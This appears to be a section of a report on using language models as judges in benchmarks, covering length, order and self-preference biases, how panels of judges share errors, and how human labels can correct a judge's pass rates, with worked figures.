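In the 2023 MT-Bench experiment, two of the three language models used as judges favoured padded answers. Kind messages often run longer than curt ones, so a judge that rewards length will seem to recognise kindness. LMSYS uses a regression to remove the effect of length from people's votes. The same method would work on a judge's verdicts, but in both cases it can't separate padding from extra care.

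A judge may prefer whichever reply comes first, so each comparison is usually run in both orders. Order matters even when there is only one reply to judge. Lee and colleagues rearranged the list of constraints, changed its formatting or moved the sections of the judge's prompt, none of which should affect a verdict. This changed between 3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 11% (Llama 3.2 3B) of verdicts. Wrong verdicts became right about as often as right ones became wrong, so most of this variation is noise, and averaging over several versions of the prompt would reduce it.

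In AttuneBench, ten of the 11 models favoured their own drafts over the replies that participants had written. Self-preference is not inevitable, since Mistral Large, as judge, ranked its own drafts eighth of 11. Choosing a judge from a different family from the models under test is usually easy, but it becomes difficult when a benchmark ranks models from every major developer.

Having the judge reason in writing before it answers is a common general remedy. Lee and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four, by 0.02 to 0.05. It also made some of them less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once in five runs on 14% of constraints with reasoning, compared with 3% without it.

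### What a panel of judges can fix

Averaging several judges' scores reduces their individual errors but not a bias they share. The three models that Kumar and colleagues tested had a median agreement of 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, slightly above the experts' 0.55. That agreement could reflect accurate judgments or a shared bias.

Suppose 60% of the variation in each judge's scores is common to all the judges, and the other 40% is noise specific to that judge. Shared bias, such as higher scores for longer replies, makes up a sixth of the common part in panel A and half of it in panel B. The rest of the common part reflects what people also see in the replies. The table gives the correlation between each panel's average score and an error-free measure of people's opinion.

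| Number of judges | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Three judges do better than one in both panels, but even an unlimited number of judges from panel B would only match a single judge from panel A. Han and Kim's clarified scoring guide made judges agree more with each other but no more with people, as one would expect if all five judges shared much of the remaining error.

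Panels of people have the same limitation. In Kumar and colleagues' Lend an Ear dataset, the average rating from several crowdworkers still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, because most of the crowdworkers rated generously and averaging can't remove a bias they share.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Only comparison with human labels can expose a shared bias. Developers can train the judge on those labels, which brought Meta's judge for AdvancedIF into much closer agreement with the experts, or use them to correct the judge's scores without retraining it.

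Suppose people label a sample of condolence messages, and the judge turns out to pass 95% of the warm ones and 40% of the cold ones. If *t* is the true share of warm messages, the judge will pass

0.95*t* + 0.40(1 − *t*)

If the judge passes 84% of model A's messages, the true share *t* is (0.84 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 80%. If it passes 78.5% of model B's, the true share is 70%. The correction restores the ten-point gap between the models, which the judge's leniency had shrunk to 5.5 points.

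The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models. Suppose B writes long messages in a style that raises the judge's pass rate for cold messages from 40% to 60%. B's overall pass rate is then 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 84.5%, and B overtakes A. Correcting with the error rates from A's messages would leave B ahead and put its share of warm messages at 81%, when the true share is 70%.

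People therefore have to label messages from every model in the ranking, which takes a lot of work. If 40% of cold messages pass, estimating that rate to within ten points requires about 92 cold messages. Only one in five of A's messages is cold, so people would have to read about 460 of them chosen at random. Those human labels alone would give A's share of warm messages to within four points, without the judge. The judge saves labour when the same labels can be reused for many later tests, as long as new models don't write in a way that changes the judge's mistakes.
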